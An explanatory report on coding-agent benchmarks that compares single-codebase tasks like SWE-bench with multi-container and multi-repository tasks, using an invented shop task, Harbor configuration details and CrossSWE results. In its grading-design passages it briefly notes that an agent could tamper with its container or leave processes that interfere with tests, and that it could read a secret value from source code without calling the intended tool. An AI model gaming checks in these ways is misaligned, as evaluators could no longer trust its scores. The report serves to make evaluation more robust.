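# Multi-container tasks in agent evaluation: do single-codebase benchmarks understate difficulty?

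## Single-codebase tasks, multi-service tasks and the claim to be tested

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work on its own. It reads and edits files, runs commands and looks at the output until it judges the job finished. Researchers and companies compare coding agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check on each attempt. Most of these benchmarks give the agent one codebase in one isolated environment, then run hidden tests on whatever it has changed. Deployed software usually consists of several programs that work together. An online shop, for example, may have a web frontend, a backend that takes orders and a database, which all have to stay running and agree on details such as what an order contains. This difference is the basis for the claim that single-codebase benchmarks understate how difficult software work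 is for agents. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) make a version of this claim in *CrossSWE*, arguing that single-repository evaluation cannot fully capture the work of keeping several codebases consistent.

### Agents, harnesses and containers

The language model inside an agent only produces text. A separate program, the harness (many papers call it a "scaffold"), gives the model its tools, runs its commands, returns the output and enforces limits on steps, time or money. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, describes a simple harness on its methods page *SWE-bench Verified*. The model takes one action, receives the result and a reminder of its remaining token budget (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), then takes another. Its tools are a command line and two file editors.

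A pass rate, the share of attempts that meet every condition for success, therefore measures a model and a harness together. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about a hundred lines of code that offers only a command line, with a version that also prompts the model to write its own tools. On the same 500 problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 70.6% in the plain harness and 75.4% in the version with tool-writing. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap, with GPT-5.6-sol solving 42.50% of the paper's tasks in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 32.50% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

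A repository holds a project's source files and their change history. A container is an isolated environment that starts from an image, a fixed package of system files, code and dependencies, so every attempt begins from the same state. Docker is the usual software for building images and running containers. Docker Compose starts several containers on one machine from a single configuration file and connects them over a private network. Kubernetes does a similar job across a group of machines. An operator declares what should be running, such as three copies of the backend, and Kubernetes starts and replaces containers to match. Each container usually holds one service, a program that runs on its own and that other programs reach over a network. The contract between two services is what they must agree on: addresses, message formats, data schemas, credentials and error behaviour.

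### The SWE-bench format

The format that most coding benchmarks still follow dates from 2023, when SWE-bench appeared. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) sets out how it works. The benchmark's builders took resolved issues, which are bug reports or requests, from 12 open-source Python repositories on GitHub, and paired each with the pull request that resolved it, a pull request being a proposed set of code changes. An attempt then goes as follows:

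1. The agent receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from just before the fix.
2. It explores and edits the repository, and its edits form a patch.
3. The evaluator runs fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the issue correctly.
4. The evaluator also runs pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the correct fix and so catch damage to other features.

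The agent never sees these tests, and one failure in either group fails the attempt.

One of the problems comes from Django, a framework for building websites. According to the issue, the username check accepts names that end in a line break. The check used a search pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The reference solution, a known correct change that the evaluator hides from the agent, replaces `$` with `\Z` in two validator classes in one file. `\Z` matches only at the very end of the text. A fail-to-pass test would submit a name with a trailing line break and check that the site rejects it, and a pass-to-pass test would submit an ordinary name and check that the site accepts it.

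In its own runs, Epoch AI puts each problem in a bare Linux container without network access and deletes the repository history that comes after the issue, so that the model can't look up the human fix. This is a clear example of a single-codebase task, with one repository, one container, and the repository's own tests used for grading.

### Where single-codebase scores stand

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers on each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro followed with harder problems in more languages. About a year ago Xia and colleagues reported 77.4% on Verified and 45.8% on Pro, the best Pro result they knew of. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro, and Claude Fable 5 was at most half a point behind on each, according to figures that R&D World (2026) took from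 Anthropic's system card.

Not all of that rise reflects greater skill. OpenAI audited 138 Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found material faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the issue never mentioned. In one case, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before any check runs. Other tests covered bugs that the task description left out. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the reference patch or word-for-word details of the problem statement for at least some tasks, presumably from training data.

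A score of 95.5% is hard to reconcile with the audit, which implies that about 82 of the 500 problems are faulty in ways that OpenAI says make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. A model that fails only 22 or 23 problems must be passing around 60 of the faulty ones. Good guesses about unstated requirements might explain part of this. But when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible, its reasoning on one of them included the detail that Django had added the unmentioned parameter around version 4.1.

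OpenAI stopped reporting Verified in February 2026 and recommended Pro. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken too, which is again hard to reconcile with a model passing 80%. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish audit results, leakage checks, the hidden requirements its tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

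Datacurve's DeepSWE avoids several of these faults. Epoch AI describes it as 113 tasks across 91 active repositories in five languages, all written from scratch rather than copied from old pull requests, with hand-written checks of observable behaviour. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* quotes one task, which is to add a step value to array slicing in ABS, a small programming language. These tasks are longer than the Django fix, but the setting is the same. The task files in Datacurve's *DeepSWE* specify a repository, a starting commit and a prebuilt image for each task.

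On version 1.1 of DeepSWE, the leading models all score about 75%. OpenAI reports 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra (InfoQ, 2026). LLM Reference, a site that catalogues benchmark results, lists 74.3% from an Anthropic system card it retrieved on November 9, 2026, and Chen and colleagues cite 75.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Scores are much lower under stricter grading, even when the tasks still involve a single codebase. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real open-source repository, and Claude Fable 5.2 led Anthropic's November comparison on it with 49.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Frontier models' single-codebase scores therefore range from about 49% to 95%, depending on the benchmark.

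### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Discussions of "realistic" or "multi-service" tasks often conflate four properties that can vary independently: the number of containers, the number of repositories, the number of places that must change, and whether the system is live while the agent works.

A multi-container task is one whose environment runs two or more containers that communicate while the agent works or while the evaluator grades the result. For example, a web application with a one-line bug and its database can run in the same container or in separate ones. The repository, the necessary edit and the running state are identical in both cases, and only the number of containers differs. With two containers, the application and the database communicate across a network boundary, so the task counts as multi-container.

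A multi-repository task requires changes in at least two repositories. A second repository that the agent only reads, for instance to see how a library behaves, does not count. Suppose that one program writes a message, another reads it, and both must adopt a new name for one field. Some companies would keep the two programs in a single repository and others in two, but two places must change either way. One container can hold either arrangement, with neither program running until the tests start. Chen and colleagues built CrossSWE this way, putting all of a task's repositories into a single Docker image.

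The Django fix illustrates how the number of places to edit can vary within a single codebase. The fix changed two validator classes. If the project had contained only one, the fix would have been half as large, in the same repository and container. A benchmark can require edits to dozens of files without involving a second codebase.

A live system is already running and in use while the agent works. The same faulty service in one container, with the same code and the same fix, can be set up as a live system or not. The agent may get the source files and a bug report, with nothing running until the tests start. Or the service may already be answering requests, so that the agent can watch the logs as the fault occurs, but a careless restart cuts off users. Some single-codebase benchmarks have begun to move toward live systems. The bug tasks in Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* come from pull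 requests that took significant runtime investigation, with logs, profiling data or steps to reproduce the fault, and the work can include starting services. These conditions are still milder than taking over a service that other people are using.

### Three readings of the claim

If a benchmark changes all four properties at once and reports a low score, the cause of that score is unclear. The meaning of "understate difficulty" is also unclear, because the phrase covers at least three different claims.

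Reading (a) is that agents score lower on multi-service tasks than on single-codebase tasks. Testing it requires running the same models in the same harness, under the same limits, on both kinds of task, and checking both sets of tests for faults. The choice of single-codebase benchmark also needs to be justified, because leading scores range from 49% to 95%. A multi-service score of 60% would be far below the leading score on SWE-bench Verified but above the one on FrontierCode. The benchmarks are also small, so chance can shift scores noticeably. An agent with a true pass rate of 75% will score within about eight points of that figure 95% of the time on 113 randomly drawn tasks, and scores on two benchmarks of this size would have to differ by roughly eleven points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Running every task several times evens out an agent's luck on each task, but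 it doesn't reduce the variation that comes from which tasks the builders picked.

Even a large and well-measured gap would not establish reading (b), that the boundary between services adds difficulty when the amount of work is equal. Multi-service tasks tend to be bigger, and agents fail bigger tasks more often. If an agent completes each half of a task 80% of the time, and the halves succeed or fail independently, it completes the whole task 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. This figure is the independence baseline, and task size alone can explain a fall from 80% to 64%. A whole-task rate well below the baseline would suggest that joining the halves adds difficulty. A rate above it is harder to interpret, because the two halves of a task are often easy together or hard together, which raises the joint rate and can hide difficulty added by the boundary. Matched pairs would be better evidence.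 Each pair would have the same application, required edits, instructions and behavioural tests, once as a single program and once as two services that communicate over a network.

Reading (c) holds that a model's single-codebase score is a poor predictor of how it will do on multi-service work, which a company choosing between models would want to know. Either (a) or (c) can be true without the other. Suppose three models score 80%, 70% and 60% on single codebases. If they score 60%, 50% and 40% on multi-service tasks, (a) is true but (c) is false, because every score has dropped by twenty points and the single-codebase scores predict the multi-service ones perfectly. If they instead score 60%, 80% and 70%, (c) is true but (a) is false, because the average is unchanged but the best model has become the worst.

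Testing (c) requires many models as well as many tasks, all run in the same harness, because a ten-point difference between harnesses is enough to reorder a leaderboard. The models' single-codebase scores also have to differ. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are half a point apart on SWE-bench Verified, which is too small a gap to predict their order on any other benchmark. Scores on DeepSWE are more spread out. When GPT-5.5 led with 70%, *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reported 58% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5% for Gemini 3 Flash.

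## Building a three-service task, and where its difficulty comes from

Whether the boundary between services makes a task harder depends on what the agent has to do at that boundary and how much of the system it can see. The small shop below, invented for this report, shows the parts of a multi-container task and makes both factors easier to discuss.

### An invented task: the empty products page

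The shop has three services: a frontend, an API and a PostgreSQL database. The frontend builds web pages and sends them to customers' browsers. For the products page, it requests `/products` from the API, which reads the `products` table in the database. The frontend caches each product list for 30 seconds.

The table used to have a column named `stock`, with the number of items left. Someone renamed the column to `quantity` to suit a new warehouse system and forgot about the API, which still contains this code:

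```python
@app.get("/products")
def list_products():
    try:
        rows = query("SELECT id, name, stock FROM products WHERE stock > 0")
    except DatabaseError as err:
        log.error(err)
        rows = []
    return {"items": rows}
```

PostgreSQL rejects the query because `stock` no longer exists. The API logs the error, then returns an empty list with status code 200 (success). The frontend receives a valid response with no products and displays an empty page. A second query, which subtracts one from `stock` when a customer places an order, fails for the same reason.

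The agent receives this ticket:

> The products page has been empty since this morning, although the warehouse has plenty of stock. Customers need to be able to see and order our products again. Other systems read our database and call our API, so please don't change the table's columns or the fields in API responses.

The ticket's last sentence gives the API's field names so that the hidden test of them is fair. Without it, the test would repeat a fault that OpenAI's audit found in SWE-bench, where some tests enforced details the issue never mentioned.

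A Compose-style sketch of the environment looks like this:

```yaml
services:
  main:                                # the agent's container
    depends_on:
      frontend: { condition: service_healthy }
    volumes: ["api-src:/work/api"]     # the API's source, editable
  frontend:
    build: ./frontend
    depends_on:
      api: { condition: service_healthy }
    healthcheck: { test: ["CMD", "curl", "-f", "http://localhost:3000/health"] }
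  api:
    build: ./api                       # restarts when its source changes
    volumes: ["api-src:/srv/api"]
    depends_on:
      db: { condition: service_healthy }
    healthcheck: { test: ["CMD", "curl", "-f", "http://localhost:8000/health"] }
  db:
    image: postgres:18
    environment: { POSTGRES_USER: shop, POSTGRES_PASSWORD: shop }
    volumes: ["./seed.sql:/docker-entrypoint-initdb.d/seed.sql:ro"]
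    healthcheck: { test: ["CMD", "pg_isready", "-h", "localhost", "-U", "shop"] }
volumes:
  api-src:
```

A health check is a command that Docker runs repeatedly inside a container to see whether the service responds. The `depends_on` lines make Compose hold a container back until the health check of another one passes. The database therefore starts first, followed by the API, the frontend and finally the agent's container. The agent's container and the API's container share the folder with the API's source, so the agent can edit the code and the API restarts with the new version. The seed file gives every new database the same contents:

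```sql
CREATE TABLE products (id int PRIMARY KEY, name text, quantity int);
INSERT INTO products VALUES (1, 'Mug', 5), (2, 'Lamp', 2), (3, 'Chair', 0);
```

The reference solution changes the two queries in the API:

```sql
SELECT id, name, quantity AS stock FROM products WHERE quantity > 0
UPDATE products SET quantity = quantity - 1 WHERE id = %s AND quantity > 0
```

The words `AS stock` keep the old field name in the API's response, where the frontend and other clients expect it. After the agent stops, a test script restores the seed quantities, waits for the frontend's 30 seconds to run out, and checks five things:

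1. The products page lists the mug and the lamp.
2. The API's response contains the mug and the lamp, each with the fields `id`, `name` and `stock`.
3. An order for a mug succeeds, and the quantity in the database falls from 5 to 4.
4. The table still has its `quantity` column.
5. The page does not list the chair, which has sold out.

Checks 1 to 3 are fail-to-pass tests, and checks 4 and 5 are pass-to-pass tests. Check 5 passes on the broken shop only because the page lists nothing.

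This is a multi-container task, but not a multi-repository one. The agent has to make changes in two places, both in the API's repository. The system runs while the agent works, but it has no real customers.

### Declaring the task in Harbor

Harbor, from the team behind Terminal-Bench (a benchmark of command-line work), is a framework for running agents on tasks in containers. Each Harbor task is a folder. For the shop, `instruction.md` would hold the ticket, `task.toml` the settings, `environment/` the container definitions, `solution/solve.sh` the reference solution and `tests/test.sh` the checks. The test script writes a score, typically 1 or 0, to a reward file.

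Before any model attempts the task, the builder can run Harbor's "oracle" agent, which executes `solve.sh`, to confirm that the reference solution passes. The untouched shop should fail, as should a shop with only one of the two queries repaired. CrossSWE similarly tests pairs of repositories with only one repaired, to show that a task needs both changes.

A single-container task usually needs only a Dockerfile, which defines how to build one image. To use several containers, the builder adds a `docker-compose.yaml` file. Harbor's *MCP Server Task* shows how this works. Harbor merges the file with its own configuration and reserves the name `main` for the agent's container. The supporting containers, or "sidecars", share a network with `main`, and the agent reaches each one by its service name, as in `http://api:8000`.

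The sidecar in that tutorial runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools to a model through a standard protocol. The agent must call one tool and save the secret value it returns. The tutorial's instruction gives the server's address with the ending `/sse`, while the settings file registers the same server under `/mcp`, which is the kind of mismatch that multi-service tasks test for.

### Design choices that change the task

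The same three services can make an easy or a hard task, depending on where the agent runs. Harbor places the agent's container inside the Compose network. Dreadnode, an AI security company, doesn't allow this on its platform. According to its *Manifest reference*, the agent works in a separate sandbox and can reach only the services that the task exposes, so an internal database can stay out of reach. *SaaSBench* (2026), which has agents build business software from scratch, puts the agent in the application's own container and gives it the address and password of a running database. Agents in *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) have the most control, because they write the Compose file and start, rebuild and restart the services themselves.

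The designer separately chooses which source code the agent can access. In the shop, the agent can read and edit the API's code, but it can only call the frontend and the database. The task in Harbor's tutorial depends on this restriction, because the secret value is a constant in the server's source and an agent that could read the file would not need to call the tool. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of debugging in distributed systems, gives the agent the full source and standard debugging tools, but withholds the scripts that reproduce the fault and the tests that the builders added. If the shop's designer gave the agent the frontend's source, it could look up which response fields the page uses instead of inferring them.

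Logs can matter even more than source code. The API's error message names the missing column, so reading the log reveals the cause. In the sketch, that message goes to Docker on the host machine, where the agent can't read it, so the agent would have to run the query itself to reproduce the error. *Vibe Code Bench* tells agents to read the logs of all services before they submit. *From Specification to Service* (2025) offers slight evidence that logs help. Its agent had a tool that fetched every container's log, and it repaired faults such as a service that kept exiting with status code 137, but these repairs don't show how the agent would have done without the logs.

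Network limits stop an agent from looking up a solution online or disturbing outside systems. Harbor's *Network Policy* offers full access, no access, or an allowlist of permitted addresses, with optional separate rules for the agent and the grader. Some cloud providers can apply some of these limits only to single-container tasks. On Daytona, for example, Harbor can cut off a Compose task completely but can't apply an allowlist to it. A comparison of single- and multi-container tasks could therefore give one group access to a package registry and the other either the whole internet or nothing.

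Grading involves a trade-off between realism and security. By default, Harbor runs the tests in the agent's own container while the other services are still up. The shop's checks need this setup because they load a page and place an order, but the agent may have altered the container. In May, Harbor (2026) introduced a separate grading environment, which receives copied files but no running processes. A builder can save evidence before shutdown, for example by exporting the database. Harbor stops the agent's container before that happens so that a leftover process can't interfere.

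Such an export would show that the `quantity` column still exists, but not that the products page loads. To test the page, the grader would have to restart the shop from the edited source. FDE-Bench, a benchmark of deployment work, rebuilds each deployment before grading. Harbor recommends separate grading and plans to make it the default, which will push builders toward checking saved files unless they arrange a rebuild.

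Every attempt also has to start from the same state. In the sketch above, the shared folder `api-src` is a named volume, and Docker keeps named volumes when it removes the containers. A second attempt on the same machine could therefore find the first agent's fix in the API's source. The command `docker compose down -v` also deletes the volumes, and *Vibe Code Bench* has agents run it before they submit. Prime Intellect, an AI company whose software can run Harbor tasks, retries a failed attempt in a fresh set of containers instead of letting the agent resume in the old ones.

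Extra containers take time and bandwidth, which adds up in training. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company generated more than 100 million attempts in about four weeks of training. If each short-lived sandbox downloads its own supporting images, every one repeats the same transfer and unpacking and needs access to an image registry. Reflection AI instead stores the image contents on the host machines and mounts them read-only in each sandbox.

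Reflection AI first isolated its sandboxes with gVisor, which handles programs' requests in place of the host operating system. As the company took on more complex tasks, including multi-container ones, a growing share of them hit compatibility limits and "subtle behavioral bugs". It moved those tasks, which included important external benchmarks, to lightweight virtual machines. Such bugs could lower scores on multi-container tasks even if the tasks were no harder than others.

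### What the agent has to do

The shop ticket requires six things that the Django fix from the previous section did not. Some are specific to multi-service systems, and others are also needed in a large single codebase.

**Tracing the symptom to another service.** The Django issue described a faulty check, and the fault was in that check's code. In the shop, the symptom appears on the products page, but the frontend works correctly. The agent has to call the API, see that it returns an empty list, and then find out whether the API or the database is responsible.

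Rafiei Oskooei, Bozoglan and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Summarization Enables Multi-Repository Bug Localization by LLMs in Microservice Architectures*, measured this kind of search on DNext, a commercial telecommunications system. DNext has 46 Java repositories, one per service, with 7,077 code files and about 1.1 million lines. They used 87 real bug tickets and treated the files that developers changed in each fix as the faulty ones, 7.2 per ticket on average.

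Their own method first summarizes every repository, folder and file in plain language. A model then reads the summaries to pick likely repositories, picks folders within them, and ranks the files in those folders. They compared it with two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and with two older models that match a ticket to code by similarity. The summary method and both assistants used GPT-4.1.

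| Method | Right repository in top 3 | At least one faulty file in top 10 | Share of faulty files found in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder (similarity) | not tested | 23% | 16% |
| GraphCodeBERT (similarity) | not tested | 62% | 34% |
| GitHub Copilot | 82% | 61% | 27% |
| Cursor | 91% | 57% | 49% |
| Summaries | 93% | 82% | 49% |

The summary method did best at finding a faulty file, but it beat Cursor at choosing a repository by only about two tickets. More tellingly, Copilot and Cursor picked the right repository out of 46 for 82% and 91% of tickets, respectively, but found a faulty file for only about 60%, even though the researchers had opened the correct repository for them before the file test.

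Random guessing would produce the opposite pattern. Three randomly chosen repositories would include the right one 6.5% of the time, while ten files randomly chosen from an average-sized repository (about 154 files) would include at least one of seven faulty files about 38% of the time. Choosing the service was therefore the easier step for these assistants, and most of the difficulty was within a single codebase.

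DNext offers little evidence about faults that span services, because almost every ticket probably had just one correct repository. For every method, the share of tickets with a correct repository in the top three equals the average share of each ticket's correct repositories that appear in the top three. These figures would normally differ if many tickets had several correct repositories. The study also covers only one company's system, with a model and assistants from 2025 that ranked files in a chat window and never queried a running service.

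A fault can lie much further from its symptom than it does in the shop. In *Backstitch*, Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied services at TikTok in which some handoffs lose the information that links a piece of work to the user's request. The request still succeeds, but the record of what caused the work is wrong. They found at least one such break in 673 of 1,133 services. Of 123 broken calls they measured, 91.1% were at least five levels deep in the graph of services that call one another. Depth gives only an upper limit on how far away the cause can be. In a set of 20 cases, though, the median repair took 90 minutes before review and release.

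**The agent must find every place to change.** If it repairs only the first query, the products reappear but customers can't order them. A text search for `stock` in the API's folder finds both queries. If orders had their own service and repository, the agent would also need to know that this repository exists and search it. Even in one repository, finding every faulty file is harder than finding one. Copilot's top ten files included at least one faulty file for 61% of the DNext tickets, but only 27% of all the faulty files.

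The obvious repair, replacing `stock` with `quantity` throughout the API, fixes the query but breaks the API's contract with the frontend, which doesn't recognise the new field name in the response. In a single program, a compiler or an ordinary test would often catch the mismatch. Here the API's tests and the frontend's tests can both pass even though the two services use different field names.

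Addresses are also part of the contract. Inside a container, `localhost` refers to that container, not other containers. *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build web applications from visual designs, therefore tells agents to use service names such as `http://backend:8000` between containers. A customer's browser is outside the private network and can't find that name, so the backend needs a different address for browsers.

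Part of the difficulty comes from state outside the code. The API's source code is consistent with itself, so nothing in it looks wrong until the agent compares it with the live table. The agent can also change that table. Renaming the column back to `stock` would fill the page again without any code edits, but it would break the warehouse system and fail check 4. Ordinary testing can change the data too. If the agent orders both lamps to test ordering, the lamp disappears from the page, and a correct repair would fail check 1 if the test script didn't restore the quantities first.

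The API restarts after each edit and briefly refuses connections, so an agent that sends a request too early may mistake the refusal for a new bug. Health checks help only if they test the right thing. The check in Harbor's tutorial confirms that a port accepts connections, and the shop's API could return a healthy status throughout the fault because its process is running.

On first start, the official PostgreSQL image loads the seed file through a temporary server that accepts connections only over a local Unix socket. A health check using that socket could pass before the data is loaded, so the check in the sketch includes `-h localhost` to connect over TCP.

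The agent can't confirm the repair by running the API's unit tests if those tests use a stand-in database that still has a `stock` column, because they would pass on the broken code and fail on the correct fix. It has to load the products page through the frontend instead, where it will still see the old, empty list for up to 30 seconds after a correct repair. It might then undo a change that worked.

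At TikTok, Dang and colleagues could not rely on functional tests either, because the requests had succeeded even before the repair. They recorded the service's behaviour while replaying a set of requests, deployed the repair, and replayed the same requests to see whether the break was gone. Incident-Arena makes verification even harder by grading repairs while traffic keeps arriving.

### When a boundary adds nothing, and when it helps

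Extra containers do not always add difficulty. If the ticket were about a spelling mistake on the products page and the agent had the frontend's source, the API and the database would play no part in the work. The original ticket also becomes much easier if the agent has root access in every container and can read the logs that Docker keeps on the host machine. It can then see in the API's log that the column `stock` does not exist, and edit two lines. This is close to the Django fix, except that the agent must also preserve the field name.

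A boundary between services can even make a fault easier to find. One request to `http://api:8000/products` shows whether the list is already empty when it leaves the API, and therefore whether the frontend is at fault. In a single program, the agent might need a debugger or extra print statements to inspect the same intermediate result. Separate logs and meaningful health endpoints also narrow the search. Another service may also contain a working example to copy. If the agent could read the warehouse system's code, it would find queries that already use `quantity`.

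Two benchmarks with the same number of containers can therefore differ greatly in difficulty. A comparison needs to specify what the agent could read, call and restart, as well as how many services were running.

### The independence baseline

The earlier example of an independence baseline had two halves, but the same reasoning covers any number of parts. Suppose a task has n parts and an attempt passes only if every part succeeds. The chance of success is the chance that part 1 succeeds, multiplied by the chance that part 2 succeeds given that part 1 did, and so on for the remaining parts. If success on one part has no effect on the chances of the others, each of these factors is simply the pass rate of that part:

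P(whole task) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a larger shop ticket needs one change each in the frontend, the API and the database, and an agent gets each change right 80% of the time, its expected pass rate for the whole ticket is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%. That is 29 points below its rate on any one part, even though the calculation includes no added difficulty from making the services agree. The effect grows with the number of parts. With ten parts at 95% each, the expected pass rate is about 60%. A lower whole-task score therefore doesn't prove that the agent has trouble coordinating changes across services.

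Real successes and failures are rarely independent, and the part rates alone allow a wide range of whole-task rates. If an agent passes each of three parts 80% of the time, its whole-task rate could be as high as 80%, which happens when the same attempts fail all three parts. It could be as low as 40% if every failing attempt fails only one part, because the three 20% failure rates then add up to 60%. If the whole-task rate is below 40%, either the whole task has a requirement that none of the parts covers, or the agent does worse on the parts when it has to handle them together.

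Averaging part rates across tasks can also mislead. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy, with a 100% pass rate on each of their three parts, and the other half are hard, with 60% on each part. The average part rate is 80%, which suggests a baseline of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. But the easy tasks always pass and the hard ones pass 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the time, so the true baseline is about 61%. An observed score of 51% would match the first estimate despite being ten points below the true baseline. Multiplying the part rates within each task before averaging over tasks avoids this error.

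The part rates also have to come from fair conditions. If the agent gets one change at a time, with the reference solution already in place for the others, it knows which service to work on, which it would have to find out for itself on the whole ticket. If it identifies the right places 90% of the time, the expected rate for the larger shop ticket drops from 51% to 46% because of search, not coordination. The agent also gets a full allowance of steps and tokens for each part run alone, but has to divide one allowance among three changes on the whole ticket. A fairer test would list the places to edit in both conditions and give the whole ticket three times the allowance.

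## CrossSWE: tasks that need changes in two repositories at once

Applying the independence baseline to real agents requires pass rates for whole tasks and for their parts. Chen and colleagues measured both for two models on CrossSWE, a benchmark from November 2026. It has 171 tasks from 165 GitHub repositories in 13 programming languages. Of these tasks, 165 involve two repositories, five involve three, and one involves five. The agent has to change every repository in the task. Some earlier benchmarks gave agents a second repository to read, but the agent's patch and the tests were limited to one.

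### Finding changes that span repositories

The builders searched GitHub for work from January 2025 to September 2026 that seemed to involve more than one codebase. They looked for pull requests, issues and commits that referred to another repository, and for related projects such as a client and the server it calls. The search was deliberately broad, so people then checked each candidate's history by hand and kept it only if at least two repositories had substantive code changes that belonged to the same piece of work. Repositories with changes only to the documentation or a changelog did not count.

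For each task, CrossSWE puts all the repositories, as they stood before the change, into one Docker image with their dependencies but without the reference patches or hidden tests. It combines the scattered issues, commit messages and release notes into one task description, which covers the fault, the expected behaviour and what has to work across the repositories. The tests are meant to check behaviour rather than the names of functions or fields.

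This setup spares the agent much of the searching that the shop ticket required. The agent has only the repositories it needs, and it knows from the description that the work spans them. WideSWE, by Wang and colleagues, instead includes up to 20 extra repositories, and the agent has to work out which repositories to change.

Of the 171 tasks, 54 add new features, 43 change a shared API, data schema or protocol, and only 22 fix bugs. One of the bug fixes is the clearest example of why a task might need changes in two repositories.

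### The oauth2-proxy and Higress example

The program oauth2-proxy stands in front of a website and makes visitors log in through a provider such as Google. Higress is a gateway, the entry point for all requests to a company's backend services. Dai explains in *API Gateway OpenID Connect Practice* that Higress's login plugin builds on oauth2-proxy's code.

After a login, the browser holds a cookie, a short text that it sends back with each request so that the server recognises the user. A server sets a cookie with a `Set-Cookie` line in its response, and one response can set several. In Dai's example, the response at the end of a login clears a temporary security cookie and sets another that contains the user's encrypted login tokens. Shortened, and with invented names and values, the two lines look like this:

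```
Set-Cookie: temp=; Expires=Mon, 24 Jun 2024 02:17:39 GMT
Set-Cookie: session=abc123; Path=/
```

Web software can usually merge repeated header lines into one, with a comma between the values. Barth (2011), in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, the web standard for cookies, advises servers not to do this with `Set-Cookie`, because cookies use commas for other purposes, such as the one after "Mon" above. The merged line would be:

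```
Set-Cookie: temp=; Expires=Mon, 24 Jun 2024 02:17:39 GMT, session=abc123; Path=/
```

A browser reads this as a single cookie named `temp`, with some stray text after the date. It never stores `session`, so the server no longer recognises the user.

In the CrossSWE task, the same kind of merging happens when the software renews a user's session, and authentication fails. To fix this, oauth2-proxy has to keep the cookies as a list, and Higress has to send each cookie in the list on its own line.

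### The joint-necessity test

A change that developers made in two repositories might work with only one of the two patches. To exclude such cases, Chen and colleagues ran each task's fail-to-pass tests on all 2^N combinations of patched and unpatched repositories, where N is the number of repositories. They kept a task only if the tests passed with every repository patched and failed in all the other combinations.

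For two repositories, there are four cases. With oauth2-proxy as repository A and Higress as repository B, they are:

| A (oauth2-proxy) | B (Higress) | What happens to the cookies | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | They end up in one header | Fail |
| Patched | Original | A supplies a list, which B does not yet handle | Fail |
| Original | Patched | B expects a list, but A has already merged them | Fail |
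| Patched | Patched | Each cookie gets its own line | Pass |

A task with three repositories has eight combinations, seven of which must fail. The one with five has 32, and 31 must fail.

The procedure shows that the developers' solution needs all of its parts, but it can't rule out a different solution that changes only one repository, such as a patch to Higress that splits the merged line back into separate cookies.

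It could also accept tasks whose two changes never interact. Suppose one test checks a change in A, another checks an unrelated change in B, and a combination counts as failing when either test fails. Both half-patched combinations would then fail, and the changes would look jointly necessary. The manual screening should have removed most pairs like this. A stricter rule would require at least one test that fails in all three incomplete combinations and passes in the complete one.

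### Results for five models

All five models ran in mini-SWE-agent, the small command-line harness described earlier, with a limit of 300 steps and $10 per task.

| Model | All tasks | One language | Several languages | Average steps | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.48% | 60.34% | 54.55% | 32.9 | $0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.63% | 52.59% | 52.73% | 152.7 | $0.29 |
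| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.29% | 52.59% | 43.64% | 29.2 | $0.52 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 45.03% | 45.61% | 43.86% | 182.1 | $0.29 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 43.86% | 45.69% | 40.00% | 141.7 | $0.34 |

GPT-6.1 Sol solved 100 of the 171 tasks (58.48%), ten more than DeepSeek. The evaluation did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, so current agents may be able to score higher.

Four of the five models, all but DeepSeek, scored lower on tasks that mix programming languages, perhaps because the agent has to express the same contract in two languages. The group of tasks is small, though. GPT-6.1 Sol's 54.55% corresponds to 30 of 55 tasks, which leaves a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

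GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the relevant code early and made a few large edits. DeepSeek and GLM spent longer exploring the repositories and then alternated between small edits and tests, but their final patches were not proportionally larger. The 300-step limit may have caused the slower models to fail some tasks. Qwen averaged 182 steps, so some of its attempts could have reached the limit, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 33 and probably rarely came close.

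### One repository at a time

Chen and colleagues also split each of the 165 two-repository tasks into two single-side tasks, one per repository, for a total of 330. Both repositories are still in the container, but only one needs a change. Two models attempted these tasks:

| Model | Joint tasks | Single-side tasks | Single-side rate squared | Steps, joint | Steps, single-side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
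| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.48% | 64.55% | 41.7% | 32.9 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.63% | 61.81% | 38.2% | 152.7 | 126.9 |

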